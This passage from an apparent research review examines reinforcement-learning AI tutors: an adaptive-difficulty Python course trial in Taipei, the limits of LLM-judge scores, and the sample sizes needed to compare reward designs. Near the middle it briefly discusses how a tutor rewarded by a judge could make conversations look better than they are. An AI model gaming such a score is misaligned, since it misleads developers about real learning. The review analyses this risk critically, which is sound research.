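Chung and colleagues provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning can help students learn more. They ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to avoid giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. A program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

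The program describes a student's knowledge of a topic with three numbers: a starting level, a ceiling and a speed of learning. It keeps many guesses at these numbers and gives more weight to those that fit the student's behaviour, including how many serious attempts a problem took and how productively the student used the chatbot. A language model estimates both. The program then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one with the highest predicted performance and assigns its first problem. After the student works on it, the program updates its guesses and plans again.

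This is an outcome objective, and the program pursues it with a simulated student. But that student is a small mathematical model that the researchers calibrated with data from a pilot course, not a language model playing a learner. The program also chooses only among four levels of difficulty, while a conversational tutor has to decide what to say.

Students took a written exam in person at the end of the course, without any digital devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.22 for beginners and almost nothing for students with some experience of Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but this assumes that students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year, and that figure varies a lot between school systems. The Hechinger Report notes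 that the students were volunteers. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. It excludes dropouts, among others, but dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts. The researchers think this engagement explains the gain, which is plausible but unproven because they didn't assign engagement at random.

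An LLM judge also gave higher scores to conversations in the adaptive group, where students asked for more explanations and fewer answers. The chatbot was identical in both groups, so the difference came from the students. The Dutch study has the same problem, but here an experiment demonstrates that a conversation's score can rise without any change in the tutor. GRPO reduces this problem in training if it compares dialogues with the same simulated student, but the problem remains when developers compare tutors that different students have used.

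Exam results and conversation scores rose together in this trial, so the score may well contain information about learning. Chung and colleagues used the score as evidence of what the student knew, not as something to maximize. This is a safer use of a judge, because the chatbot isn't rewarded for making a conversation look better than it is.

### No direct comparison of the rewards

None of the 88 studies in Adak and colleagues' corpus measures what human learners learn from tutors that differ only in their reward. Neither do the other studies discussed above. The corpus isn't exhaustive, so such a trial may exist elsewhere. The versions of StudentSim's chess tutor differed in their rewards, but the players who rated them weren't tested on what they had learned.

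Chi and colleagues and Shen and colleagues each used older tutoring programs to teach real students with policies trained on different rewards. Their experiments show that researchers can compare rewards this way. But all of these rewards came from students' results, so the experiments don't show how an outcome reward compares with a rubric.

A modern version could train copies of the same model on the same problems, rewarding them for learning gains, rubric scores or both, and then randomly assign students to the resulting tutors. Khan Academy already splits conversations between versions of Khanmigo in this way and gets results within two weeks. But its main measure is performance on the next question on the same skill, and the lasting effect of one version can't be isolated in a student who has used several. A better test would keep each student with the same tutor for a whole term and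 end with an exam.

A trial would need about 700 students per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations on the exam, which is how much the adaptive order gained over the fixed one in Taipei. With background data as informative as Chung and colleagues', it would need about 540 per tutor. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many students.
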